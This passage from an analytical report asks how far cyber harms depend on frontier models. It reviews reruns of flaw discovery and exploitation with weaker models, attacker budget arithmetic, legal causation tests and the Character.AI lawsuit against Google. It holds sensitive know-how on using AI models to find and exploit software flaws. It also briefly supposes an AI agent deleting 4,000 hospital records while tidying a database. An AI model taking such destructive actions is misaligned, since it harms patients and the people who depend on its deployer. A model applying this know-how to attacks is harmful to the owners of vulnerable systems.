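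Vidoc Security also sells security tools, and its report gives no count of false alarms. That is a serious gap because the FreeBSD file came in 42 parts, and an agent could have reported something else in 41 of them. Vidoc didn't try to reproduce the exploit either.

### Searching a whole codebase

Giving a model the right file still spares it most of the search. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that sends every file in a project to a cheap model, which writes a briefing on the file, looks for flaws, and then re-examines its findings over several rounds.

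He first tried the scanner on the file with the known FreeBSD flaw. Across six models, it found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and correctly did not report it in 17 of 18 runs on the repaired file. GPT-OSS-20b raised no false alarms here, though it had raised one every time in the earlier test of repaired code. The extra rounds of checking seem to have fixed most of the problem without changing the model.

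The scanner then went through all of the roughly 35,000 files in the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic checks, and Fort reviewed the top 30 to 40 with help from coding assistants. Some were real bugs, including one that a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed and another, about 26 years old, whose severity was still undecided. All the work, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost less than $100.

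These new bugs are in one way better evidence than the replay of the old flaw, because nobody could have given the model a hint about them. But they are different bugs, and Fort doesn't report that the scanner found the OpenBSD flaw or that the FreeBSD flaw would have ranked among the top 40 in a full scan of the unrepaired kernel. If it had ranked 300th, a reviewer would probably never have seen it. AISLE later said that it and Anthropic were each credited with three FreeBSD security advisories in the same release cycle. That is the company's own account, and equal counts don't show that the flaws were equally hard to find.

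An independent rerun shows that a single attempt can be misleading. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran AISLE's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models that fit on one consumer graphics card. Both seemed to miss the known flaw. Gemma 4 31B had invented a safety check that wasn't in the code, but it found the flaw in all 17 further scans of the same file, so the first miss was bad luck. GPT-OSS-20b had spotted the flaw and then dropped it as uncertain. When clearbluejar repeated the checking stage, the finding survived 11 times out of 14.

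Repeating the runs didn't eliminate the false alarms. Gemma's first run reported 30 flaws, and only one was real. An extra stage, which prompted the model to check whether an attacker could reach each reported flaw, cut the 30 to five. When clearbluejar separately fed in the known FreeBSD flaw, the stage kept it in five of five trials. The result is promising, but clearbluejar added the stage after reading the 30 reports, so it needs to be tested on code that wasn't used to design it.

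Niels Provos, who added the faulty code to OpenBSD in 1998, describes testing models on the flaw in a post on the blog of APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region. In his harness, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the flaw by reading the code, and Opus 4.6 then reproduced the crash with some manual steering. Provos already knew the answer when he steered the model, so this isn't a clean test of unaided discovery. In a later run without steering, the open-weight model GLM 5.1 found an unreported 18-year-old flaw in a widely used library, though Provos still needed Opus 4.7 and his own analysis to judge how serious it was.

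Model quality still mattered, since a small version of Qwen couldn't operate the harness. APNIC's article puts the cost of an investigation at about $30 with Sonnet and $150 with Opus. GLM 5.1 was in the same range as Sonnet because it used more text.

*Code-Augur* (2026) reports an even cheaper result. With its harness, DeepSeek V4 Pro needed two and a quarter hours and $1.39 to find a wolfSSL flaw that Mythos Preview had reported first. But DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April, so criminals could not have used this combination when Anthropic made its announcement on 7 April. The result would count in the baseline for a harm in July.

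### From finding a flaw to exploiting it

A test that measures only whether a model finds a flaw can miss the largest difference between two models. Suppose a frontier model finds a certain kind of flaw in 60 per cent of attempts and can exploit half of those it finds, while a weaker model finds 50 per cent and can exploit 2 per cent of them. The two look almost equal on discovery alone, but the frontier model both finds and exploits the flaw in 30 per cent of attempts, compared with 1 per cent for the weaker model.

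*Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) tested twelve set-ups using open-weight models three times each on ten tasks. In almost every run, the model identified the faulty function and the missing check, but the set-ups differed in whether they could then produce an input that triggered the flaw. Models with fewer than 27 billion parameters solved none of the tasks that separated strong set-ups from weak ones.

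AISLE asked its models only to describe how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw, not to exploit it. Their answers sounded plausible, but Fort accepts that exploitation may depend more on frontier models than discovery does.

Anthropic's own comparisons support this. Carlini and colleagues tested whether models could turn flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. They also report that an outside company got Opus 4.6 to exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but only with human guidance.

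Two academic benchmarks also show a large gap between Mythos Preview and weaker models. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results from ExploitBench, where all models used the same harness and turn limit. Mythos Preview reached the most serious outcome on 21 of 41 flaws, and no other model reached it on any, though one rival did so on two flaws with a private harness. On ExploitGym, a set of 898 flaws with a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times and Opus 4.6 succeeded 15 times.

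Anthropic ran the Claude trials, but ExploitBench's scoring was automatic and its creators checked the results. These tests give every model the flaw at the start, which is fair because they measure only the exploitation step. Of the evidence in the dispute, they come closest to a proper substitution test because they include Mythos Preview, test the models under matched conditions and count every attempt.

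Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, notes that the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which succeeded 120 times on ExploitGym, was smaller. A harm that required this level of skill might therefore have been possible without Mythos Preview. However, some comparisons understated the gap because testers used an early version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found that the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger.

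### What happened on real software

Results from everyday use avoid the hints and artificial limits of a rerun, but they make it harder to tell how much is due to the model and how much to the effort behind it. Epoch AI's June review found that publicly recorded high-severity and critical flaws at 21 organisations were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in usage credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. Epoch AI was therefore unsure how much discovery had improved on a fixed budget, although it had found a clear jump in exploitation.

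Mosk used Chinese technology companies, which could use domestic AI models but not Anthropic's, as the baseline for companies that had early access. Companies with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese group. The baseline is sensible because it includes weaker AI, but the two groups had different budgets. A company with free credits and a new security programme would probably have found more flaws with any decent model.

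Results for two well-known projects seem to conflict. In curl, a tool for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more than earlier tools. In Firefox, Mythos Preview found 271 of the 423 security flaws fixed in April, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*.

The order of the scans may explain part of the curl result. Other AI tools had already found a dozen or more flaws in curl, so the easiest ones were gone. But in Firefox, Mythos Preview found hundreds more bugs after Opus 4.6 had already found 112. That is fairly good evidence that Mythos Preview is better at finding bugs, although the result could also reflect a more thorough search. A clean test would give both models fresh copies of the same code and the same amount of money to spend.

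Epoch AI thinks the practical gain in discovery came more from fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered. Tests that record only whether a model found the flaw measure neither.

### How a hundred weak attempts can match a strong one

A low success rate doesn't make a model useless to an attacker who can keep trying. If a model succeeds in 2 per cent of attempts, it fails in 98 per cent. The chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.98^100, or about 13 per cent, so the chance of at least one success is

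1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87 per cent.

Reaching 95 per cent takes 149 attempts. But this arithmetic only helps the attacker under certain conditions.

| Conditions | Chance of a usable success |
|---|---|
| One attempt, because a failure alerts the victim | 2% |
| 100 independent attempts, with an automatic test for success | 87% |
| 100 independent attempts, but time to check only ten of the results | 18% |
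| 100 attempts at a task where the model makes the same mistake every time | 0% |

An attacker can easily recognise success when a program crashes or a file opens, but it is much harder when the output is a written report that would look convincing even if it were false. In the third row, the outputs probably include the correct answer, but the attacker is unlikely to identify it.

Independence is just as important. Opus 4.6 solved 15 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, or 1.7 per cent. That average is close to the 2 per cent in the example, but it could mean either that the model has a small chance on every task or that it can solve 15 tasks reliably and the rest never. In the second case, another hundred attempts at an unsolved task would achieve nothing. Only repeated runs on the same task can distinguish the two cases.

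Matching budgets means comparing money and time as well as the number of attempts. Suppose a weak model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 2 per cent of the time, while a frontier model costs $10 and succeeds 30 per cent of the time. With $100, an attacker gets 100 attempts with the weak model, for an 87 per cent chance of at least one success, or ten with the frontier model, for a 97 per cent chance. The frontier model may therefore add little for a patient attacker who can test results privately, but it greatly improves the odds for an attacker who has only one chance.

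Hacktron's *Why Mythos doesn't matter for us* makes the same case with measurements. Hacktron, which sells automated code scanning, tested eight models on two known flaws in a widely used login tool. GPT-5.4 Nano found one of the flaws in 1 of 10 runs, at about $2.80 a run. Opus 4.6 found it in all seven of its runs, at about $79 each. Twenty runs of GPT-5.4 Nano would have an 88 per cent chance of finding the flaw and would cost $56.

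Hacktron took these measurements before removing false alarms. The small model produced about 78 candidate flaws per run, so twenty runs could leave up to 1,560 to check, compared with about 260 from one run of Opus 4.6. Checking them could easily cost more than using the small model saves. One success in ten runs is also too little evidence for a reliable estimate of the success rate. If the true rate were 3 per cent, twenty runs would have only a 46 per cent chance of producing at least one success.

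### What a failed rerun proves

A success with a weaker model is stronger evidence than a failure. If an older model completes the whole task without hints, at a cost the actors could afford, then it was capable of the task, even if it failed in other tests. If it succeeds only with hints, or only on one step, the test shows only that it can do the task with that help, or that it can do that step.

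If a weaker model fails, that shows only that it didn't succeed with one harness, prompt and budget. The harness may have been poor, a safeguard may have blocked a step, or the rebuilt environment may have lacked something the original had. Running the original model in the rebuilt environment helps to catch the last problem, because if that model also fails, the environment may be the cause.

With only a few attempts, the result can depend heavily on luck. After n failures in a row, the highest success rate that fits the data at the usual 95 per cent level is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

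| Failures in a row | Success rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 18 | 15% |
| 100 | 3% |

Three failures, the number in several of the Mythos tests, can't rule out a model that succeeds more than half the time. David and Gervais acknowledge that three attempts per task are too few to estimate small success rates. Even 100 failures may be too few for the budget calculation, since a true success rate of 2 per cent would still fit the data and would give an attacker who keeps trying a good chance of success.

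If the best weaker models the actors could have used all fail repeatedly in good harnesses, while the original model usually succeeds, the harm probably depended on the frontier model. For the Mythos Preview of April 2026, the evidence on exploitation comes close to that standard, but the evidence on discovery doesn't, because Opus 4.6, which anyone could buy, found both of the best-known flaws when it had the right file and a good harness.

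A useful report of a failed rerun gives enough detail for someone else to challenge it. For example, it might state that the original model succeeded in 12 of 20 attempts, while an older model with the same tools and a budget of $50 per attempt failed in all 20, so the older model's true success rate is probably below 14 per cent. A critic who suspects that the harness caused the failures can then try a better one.

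## Estimating how much of the harm depended on the frontier model

Reruns give an investigator success rates, but the investigator can't determine from those alone what caused a particular harm. The usual starting point in law is the *but-for test*, under which one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. Suppose a gang uses a frontier model to break into a payroll company and steal bank details, and nothing else available to the gang would have worked. The model was then a but-for cause of the theft.

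Now suppose the gang also had an open-weight model ready on a rented server. It was good enough for the job, and the gang would have switched to it if the frontier model had failed. The theft would have happened without the frontier model, so under the but-for test the frontier model didn't cause it. But the frontier model found the flaw and wrote the code that got the gang in, and the open-weight model was never used.

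Lawyers have long argued about such cases. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, someone gives a victim a lethal dose of poison, but another injury kills the victim before the poison takes effect. The injury plainly caused the death, although the victim would have died without it. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, call this preemptive causation. They distinguish it from duplicative causation, as when two fires, each large enough to destroy a house, merge and burn it down. Under the but-for test, neither fire caused the destruction. The test would give the same odd result if the gang had run both models at once and each had found a way in.

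One common fix is to describe the harm in more detail. With the open-weight model, the gang would not have broken in at 3.12 a.m. with exactly that code, so the frontier model was necessary for the break-in described that way. Wright and Puppe object that this assumes the conclusion. Adding a victim's hat to the description of an injury could prove in the same way that the hat contributed to it. For AI incidents, this method would make every harm depend on whichever model the attackers used. The time of the break-in belongs in the description only if it affected the outcome, for example if the open-weight model would have needed another week and the company would have fixed the flaw by then.

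### Two better tests

The legal theorists Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré proposed a better test in 1959. Under their test, a condition is causally relevant if it is needed to complete a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the result. Richard Wright revived and clarified it in 1985 and named it NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". According to Fumerton and Kress's *Causation and the Law* (2001), most scholars consider Wright's version an improvement on the original.

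For the payroll theft, one sufficient set contains a server with an unrepaired flaw, a gang that wanted to attack it, and a running model that could exploit the flaw. Without the model, the rest of the set would not be enough for the theft, so the use of the frontier model caused it. The open-weight model did not cause it, because nobody ran that model, so the set that contains it was never complete. If the gang had run both models and both had broken into the server, each would count as a cause.

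An investigator can also use NESS to answer the frontier question, provided they specify which property of the model mattered. Wright and Puppe stress that causation holds between particular properties of events, not between whole events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a driver who speeds through a town in a Mercedes and hits someone. The speed may matter to a claim for the injury, while the make of the car may not. In the payroll case, the sufficient set needs a model at least as good as the open-weight one. The frontier model meets that requirement, so its use caused the theft, but its extra ability did not.

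A common objection to NESS is that it relies on general laws about which conditions are sufficient for an outcome, and such laws are reliable mainly for simple physical processes. No known law predicts when a gang will attack or whether a model will find a flaw on a given run.

The other repair is the definition of *actual causation* by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, which keeps the but-for test but lets the investigator hold some other facts as they actually were. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) sets out the latest of three versions and proves that it is the strictest. In the payroll case, the open-weight model never ran. If the investigator holds that fact fixed and removes the frontier model, no theft occurs, so the frontier model was a cause. If both models had run and got in, removing just one would not prevent the theft,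 because the other would still have got in. Preventing it would require removing both, so each model would be only part of a cause.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) adds a contrast to this definition, so that the test is whether one event *rather than another* caused the result. Using the frontier model rather than no model caused the theft, but using it rather than the open-weight model did not, because the gang would have got in with either. This form suits the frontier question best because applying it requires naming the comparison.

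An investigator can therefore report, without contradiction, that the frontier model caused the payroll theft and that the theft would have happened anyway. Wright and Puppe make a similar distinction in law. They treat the fact that a victim would have been just as badly off anyway as a possible limit on liability, separate from causation.

### Harm compared with what

Formal definitions of harm also need a comparison. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure the harm of an action by how much better off the person would have been under a default action. Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Both lead to 80 per cent survival, but only the second kills people who would have survived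 untreated. They are half of the 20 per cent it kills, or 10 per cent of all patients.

That calculation takes no treatment as the default. Richens and colleagues suggest using a placebo as the default when judging a medicine, and standard clinical practice when judging a negligent doctor. In the payroll theft, suppose the gang stole $10 million with the frontier model and would have stolen $7 million with the open-weight model and nothing without AI. The harm is $10 million if the default is no AI, and $3 million if the default is the open-weight model. The definition gives an exact figure only after someone chooses the default.

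Beckers and colleagues define harm using a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. An event harms someone if it causes an outcome that is worse than both the default and some alternative. They accept that people will disagree about the default and consider this a strength. In one of their examples, an AI system misses an operable brain tumour and the patient dies. The family and the hospital can agree on every fact about the scan and still disagree about the default. The family compares the result with what a human doctor would probably have found, while the hospital argues that the system is more accurate overall and that the comparison should stay within the best available policy.

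Their definition also deals with preemption. In one example, a military drone mistakenly bombs a refugee camp just before rebels would have killed everyone there. Most people would say the drone harmed the refugees, even though they would have died anyway. If the investigator takes a normal day without a theft as the default, the frontier model harmed the payroll company, even if the gang had another way to commit the theft. This is a reasonable way to describe what happened to the company, but it doesn't show whether keeping the frontier model off the market would have helped.

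### The probability of necessity

So far we have assumed that the investigator knows whether the open-weight model would have worked. In practice the evidence is usually a set of success rates, so the finding has to be a probability. The *probability of necessity* is the probability that a harm that happened would not have happened without a given factor. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show what an investigator can infer about it from success rates.

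Suppose one kind of attack succeeds 5 per cent of the time without AI, 20 per cent with widely available models and 30 per cent with a frontier model. In 1,000 attempts with the frontier model, 300 succeed. If a better tool never hinders an attacker, those 300 include the 200 that would have succeeded with a widely available model, and those 200 include the 50 that would have succeeded without AI.

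| What the successful attack needed | Attacks | Share of successes |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50 | 17% |
| Some AI, but a widely available model was enough | 150 | 50% |
| The frontier model | 100 | 33% |

The last figure is one minus the ratio of the two success rates, or 1 − 20/30, which is about 33 per cent. It is the probability that an attack which has already succeeded needed the frontier model. People often confuse it with the ten-percentage-point difference between the two rates, or with the 50 per cent increase from one to the other.

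The assumption that better tools never hinder, which Tian and Pearl call monotonicity, matters a great deal. Without it, the 200 attacks that would succeed with a widely available model need not be among the 300 that succeed with the frontier model. The two groups might not overlap at all, perhaps because the models are good at different kinds of software. In that case all 300 successes needed the frontier model. The success rates would look exactly the same. If the frontier model succeeds with probability p_f and the widely available one with probability p_w, the probability of necessity (PN) lies between these bounds:

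max(0, 1 − p_w/p_f) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − p_w)/p_f).

In the example, the lower bound is 33 per cent. The formula for the upper bound gives 0.80/0.30, which is more than 1, so the upper bound is 100 per cent and excludes no values.

Monotonicity is doubtful for AI models. A frontier model's safeguards may block a step that a downloaded model would carry out. Luck is probably a more important reason, since the same model can find a flaw on one run and miss it on the next. If success depended only on luck, the weaker model would still fail in 80 per cent of the cases where the frontier model succeeded, so the probability of necessity would be 80 per cent. But targets that are easy for one model tend to be easy for another, so the answer is probably between 33 and 80 per cent.

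Information about the particular target can change the answer completely. Suppose half of all targets are poorly defended and half are well defended.

| Targets | Success with widely available model | Success with frontier model | Successes that needed the frontier model, if better tools never hinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly defended | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| Well defended | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| All | 20% | 30% | 33% |

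An investigator with only the averages would report 33 per cent for any successful attack. If the payroll company was well defended, the right figure is 100 per cent. This holds without assuming monotonicity, because the weaker model never succeeds against well-defended targets.

*The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) explains why this problem is hard in medicine. In its example, 30 per cent of people recover from a headache with aspirin and 12 per cent without it. Someone can use those rates directly to decide whether to take an aspirin. But a person who took one and recovered can conclude only that the aspirin was responsible with a probability between 60 and 100 per cent, because nobody can observe the same headache both with and without the aspirin.

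AI investigators have an advantage here because they can run two models on identical copies of the same target. On ExploitGym, the set of 898 software flaws discussed earlier, Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times and Opus 4.6 succeeded 15 times. Between 90 and 100 per cent of Mythos Preview's successes were therefore on flaws that Opus 4.6 didn't exploit, depending on how many flaws both models exploited. If the comparison is GPT-5.5, which succeeded 120 times, the lower figure falls to 24 per cent. A list of the flaws each model exploited would show the overlap, and repeated runs would show how much of it was luck.

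The same method works less well when people did part of the job, because an investigator can reset a server but can't make an operator forget how the attack works. In those cases, knowing the intermediate steps can help. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that even partial knowledge of the causal structure can narrow the bounds on the probability of causation. *Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect* (2022) extends these bounds to causes with more than two levels, as when an investigator compares no AI, a widely available model and a frontier model.

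### More likely than not

Civil courts commonly ask whether something more likely than not caused the harm, which would mean a probability of necessity above 50 per cent. If the success rate with the frontier model is more than twice the rate with the alternative, the lower bound on that probability is above 50 per cent. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often used such a ratio as a criterion, and that this is a conservative reading of the standard.

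| Comparison | Success rates | Ratio | Bounds on the probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model against no AI | 30% and 5% | 6 | 83–100% |
| Frontier model against widely available model | 30% and 20% | 1.5 | 33–100% |
| Stronger frontier model against widely available model | 50% and 20% | 2.5 | 60–100% |
| Both models on an easier task | 90% and 70% | 1.3 | 22–33% |

The first two rows describe the attack in the main example. A court could find that the attack probably would not have succeeded without AI, but the rates alone would not establish the same about the frontier model.

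They would not establish the opposite either. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) warns against treating a ratio below 2 as proof that the probability is below 50 per cent. To show that its frontier model probably made no difference, a developer needs a low upper bound, as in the last row. The upper bound is below 100 per cent only if the two success rates add up to more than 100 per cent. Success rates alone therefore cannot show this for difficult attacks, which usually fail with any model.

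Courts disagree about how much weight to give the ratio. According to *Causality and Association* (2007), some American decisions accept a ratio above 2 as enough, while equally good legal authority does not strictly require one. In the Australian case *Seltsam*, the plaintiff argued that asbestos had caused a kidney cancer even though the ratio was below 2. The judge accepted that statistical evidence can meet the standard, either alone or together with other evidence.

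Wright and Puppe think a court should form a belief about the particular case rather than rely on a bare statistical probability. This seems right for AI incidents, where the logs may contain better evidence than a statistic. If a log shows that the frontier model completed a step at which every available substitute repeatedly fails, that is more convincing than an average over other people's attacks.

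Small samples can also change the finding. In the imaginary intrusion of July 2026 discussed earlier, the frontier model completed a simulated attack in seven of ten attempts and Kimi K3 in one of ten. If these were the true rates, the lower bound would be 86 per cent. But with so few attempts, true rates of 60 and 35 per cent would also fit the data reasonably well. The lower bound would then be 42 per cent, too low to meet the standard by itself.

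Treating these probabilities as shares of blame is also a mistake. Dawid and colleagues point out that the probabilities for different causes of the same harm can add up to more than 100 per cent, since a smoker's cancer may have needed both the smoking and the polluted air. Likewise, the payroll theft may have needed both the frontier model and the company's failure to repair its server.

### When attackers choose their own tools

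The bounds above assume that attackers who use the frontier model face the same kinds of targets as everyone else. Tian and Pearl use an invented lawsuit to show how badly this assumption can mislead. In a drug trial, 16 of every 1,000 people who took the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 who didn't. From these rates, the probability that the drug was responsible for a given user's death would appear to be only 12.5 per cent. But among people who chose for themselves whether to take it, only 2 of every 1,000 users died, compared with 28 of every 1,000 non-users.

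Half the people in that second group chose the drug, so the deaths among non-users come to 14 per 1,000 people in the whole group. The trial found the same death rate when nobody took the drug. So everyone who would have died without the drug was among those who avoided it. The users who died would have lived without it, which makes the probability of necessity 100 per cent.

Something similar could easily happen with AI, because attackers may save the strongest model for the hardest targets. Suppose investigators have logs of 1,000 attacks, rerun a representative sample with the widely available model, and find that it succeeds 20 per cent of the time.

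| Model the attackers chose | Attacks | Actual successes | Successes if all had used the widely available model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely available | 500 | 150 | 150 |
| Frontier | 500 | 150 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 300 | 200 |

The reruns show that the widely available model would have succeeded in about 200 of the 1,000 attacks. Attackers who chose that model account for 150 of these successes, which leaves 50 against the harder targets. The frontier model succeeded against 150 of the harder targets, so at least 100 of those successes, or 67 per cent, depended on it. This lower bound holds even without assuming monotonicity. Someone who had only the logs would conclude that the frontier model added nothing, because both groups of attackers succeeded 30 per cent of the time.

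### One attack and a year of attacks

A rerun assumes that someone makes the attempt. But a frontier model can also encourage people to attack more often, or let them do more damage when they succeed. The total harm over a year is the product of four numbers. This invented example uses the same success rates as before.

| | With widely available models | With the frontier model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
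| Attackers | 100 | 100 | None |
| Attempts per attacker | 10 | 15 | × 1.5 |
| Success rate | 20% | 30% | × 1.5 |
| Damage per success | $50,000 | $60,000 | × 1.2 |
| Total damage | $10 million | $27 million | × 2.7 |

Rerunning these attacks would suggest that 33 per cent of the successes needed the frontier model. But a third of the attempts would not have happened without it. Including the successes from those attempts, 250 of the 450 successes, or 56 per cent, depended on the frontier model. The frontier model also increased the damage from each success, so 63 per cent of the total damage depended on it. An investigator who reports only the rerun result could therefore greatly understate the frontier model's effect on society.

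*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating AI risk from the same four numbers. Most of the researchers work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

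The researchers used past incidents and expert review to estimate the yearly damage from each kind of attack if attackers had little or no AI. They divided each attack into steps and gave each step a probability of success. Estimators then judged how these estimates would change if attackers had an AI that could solve particular tasks on two hacking benchmarks. A computer drew thousands of values from the estimators' ranges and combined them into a distribution of total damage.

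With the best AI of late 2025, the estimated damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios. No single factor explained most of the increase across scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. Murray and colleagues divide an increase among factors that multiply by taking logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. In the table above, this method assigns about 41 per cent of the increase to extra attempts, 41 per cent to the higher success rate and 18 per cent to the greater damage per success.

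The estimates are very uncertain. Of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached, nine helped estimate the effect of AI, and they covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the estimates while playing five different experts, and one human expert checked them for implausible values.

Both humans and an AI made estimates for the ransomware scenario, so the two can be compared. The AI's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70 per cent lower. Because the factors are multiplied together, modest differences compound quickly. If three factors are each half as large, the total is one-eighth as large. The humans' estimates of the increase in total risk were much higher than the AI's, in some cases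 more than ten times as high.

Nobody knows whether the human or the AI estimates were closer, because there are too few recorded harms from AI to check either set against. One human expert gave a figure with AI that was a third of the figure without it, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. The AI estimators sometimes predicted less help from a model that could solve harder tasks, even though that model could also solve all the easier ones.

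In two scenarios, large-company ransomware and state espionage, the AI estimators even rated the risk lower with AI than without it. Their rationale was that current tools might slow down or mislead skilled attackers. Monotonicity could plausibly fail this way, since Claude gave the attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign passwords that didn't work. But Murray and colleagues trace part of the drop to a flaw in the estimates. The AI estimators gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which cut off the rare expensive attacks and lowered the average.

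These models measure the effect of AI as a whole, because their baseline contains little or no AI. An investigator could adapt them by entering the benchmark score of the best widely available model, then the frontier model's score, and comparing the results. But the two scores may be close, and the difference in results could easily be smaller than the disagreement among the estimators. The models also leave out defenders' use of AI and assume that attackers can get past any safeguards. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and consider the results more useful for comparing risks.

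A new kind of attack is particularly hard to model because there is no past rate from which to estimate how many attacks to expect. If unskilled hackers have never attacked the control systems of a uranium plant, for example, the baseline is zero attempts, and any success that only the frontier model made possible has a probability of necessity of 100 per cent.

Averages can also hide rare disasters. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) compares a process with and without AI by replacing the range of outcomes at one stage and recalculating the total. When data on AI failures are scarce, it starts from a similar non-AI process and adds a small chance of an extreme loss. An investigator could use the same method to compare a frontier model with a widely available one. Suppose every successful attack with the widely available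 model causes $1 million in damage. With the frontier model, 99 in 100 attacks also cause $1 million, but one causes $200 million. An investigator who studied only the 99 ordinary attacks would find no sign that the damage depended on the frontier model, even though the remaining attack caused two-thirds of the total.

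## Dividing responsibility between the upstream developer and others

A harm can depend entirely on a frontier model and still be mainly the fault of someone other than its developer. Suppose a hospital connects a frontier model to its patient records, gives it permission to delete them, and ignores two warnings from its own staff. The model then deletes 4,000 records while tidying the database. A weaker model couldn't have operated the database, so the harm was frontier-specific. But most people would hold the hospital more responsible than the developer, because the hospital chose the permissions and ignored the warnings.

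To decide whether a developer's carelessness caused a harm, a court imagines the same events without the carelessness, whereas a substitution test imagines them without the model. Suppose the developer of the model in the payroll theft had carelessly left out a filter against hacking, but the gang knew a reliable way around that filter. The theft would have happened even without the developer's mistake, though not without the model. Conversely, if a small, old model injures someone because of its reckless design, the developer's mistake is a but-for cause of an injury that didn't depend on frontier capabilities.

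### What each link in the chain can know and control

Several organisations are usually involved between a model's training and the harm it does to someone. The table includes modifiers, who change someone else's model, usually by *fine-tuning* it (training it further on new examples).

| Link | What it can usually know | What it can usually control |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream developer | How the model did in tests, and patterns of misuse across customers | Training, built-in safeguards and, for a closed model, who has access |
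| Cloud provider | Who rents the machines, but seldom what they do with them | Whether to keep supplying them |
| Modifier | What the extra training was meant to change | The altered model's behaviour, and whether to test or publish it |
| Deployer | Who the users are, and which data and systems the model can reach | The harness, permissions, monitoring and human approval |
| User | The purpose of the task | The instructions, and whether to check the result |
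| Victim | Its own weak points | Passwords, repairs and backups |

The upstream developer may know that its model can break into servers but not that a particular customer is a thief, while the deployer may know that the model can reach the payroll system but not how good it is at hacking. If neither tells the other, both can truthfully say they didn't foresee the harm.

One organisation can also fill several roles at once. In the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI trained the models, built the test, set the permissions and ran the agents, so there was no separate deployer to share responsibility with. Publishing a model's weights spreads responsibility more widely, because the developer gives up control over access and can no longer correct downloaded copies.

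### Google and the Character.AI lawsuit

The best-known attempt to hold an upstream company liable concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app whose characters imitate people. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google. Google objected that it had neither made nor distributed the app.

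In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let claims proceed against Google as a component maker and as an aider and abettor. At that stage the court had to treat the complaint's factual allegations as true, so it did not decide whether they were.

According to the complaint, the founders developed a language model called LaMDA at Google, but Google refused to release it in 2021 on safety and fairness grounds. They left that November to start their own company. Google began supplying the new company with cloud computing in 2023. In August 2024, Google agreed to pay $2.7 billion to license the company's model and rehired both founders.

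Under the Florida rule that the court applied, a component maker can be liable for a finished product in two situations:

- the component was itself defective and caused the harm;
- the component maker substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

The court held that Google would not be a component maker if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public. It compared this to an earlier case in which a generic drug maker had copied another company's label. Garcia's claim survived because she alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's development, and that the app could not have existed without Google's computing hardware.

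Supplying something the app needed can't be enough on its own to make a supplier responsible, since the app also needed electricity. The court treated the hardware as evidence of Google's close involvement. It contrasted the case with one in which a company had designed car seats with the carmaker but had not substantially participated in integrating them into the car.

The aiding and abetting claim required actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial assistance. Garcia pointed to internal Google research on LaMDA's dangers. The court also distinguished Google's services from Twitter's in *Twitter v. Taamneh*, a 2023 Supreme Court case. The terrorist group ISIS had used the same Twitter service as everyone else, whereas Google had allegedly adapted its services to Character Technologies' needs. By that reasoning, a developer that builds a special version of a model for a single customer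 looks more like Google than one that sells every customer the same access.

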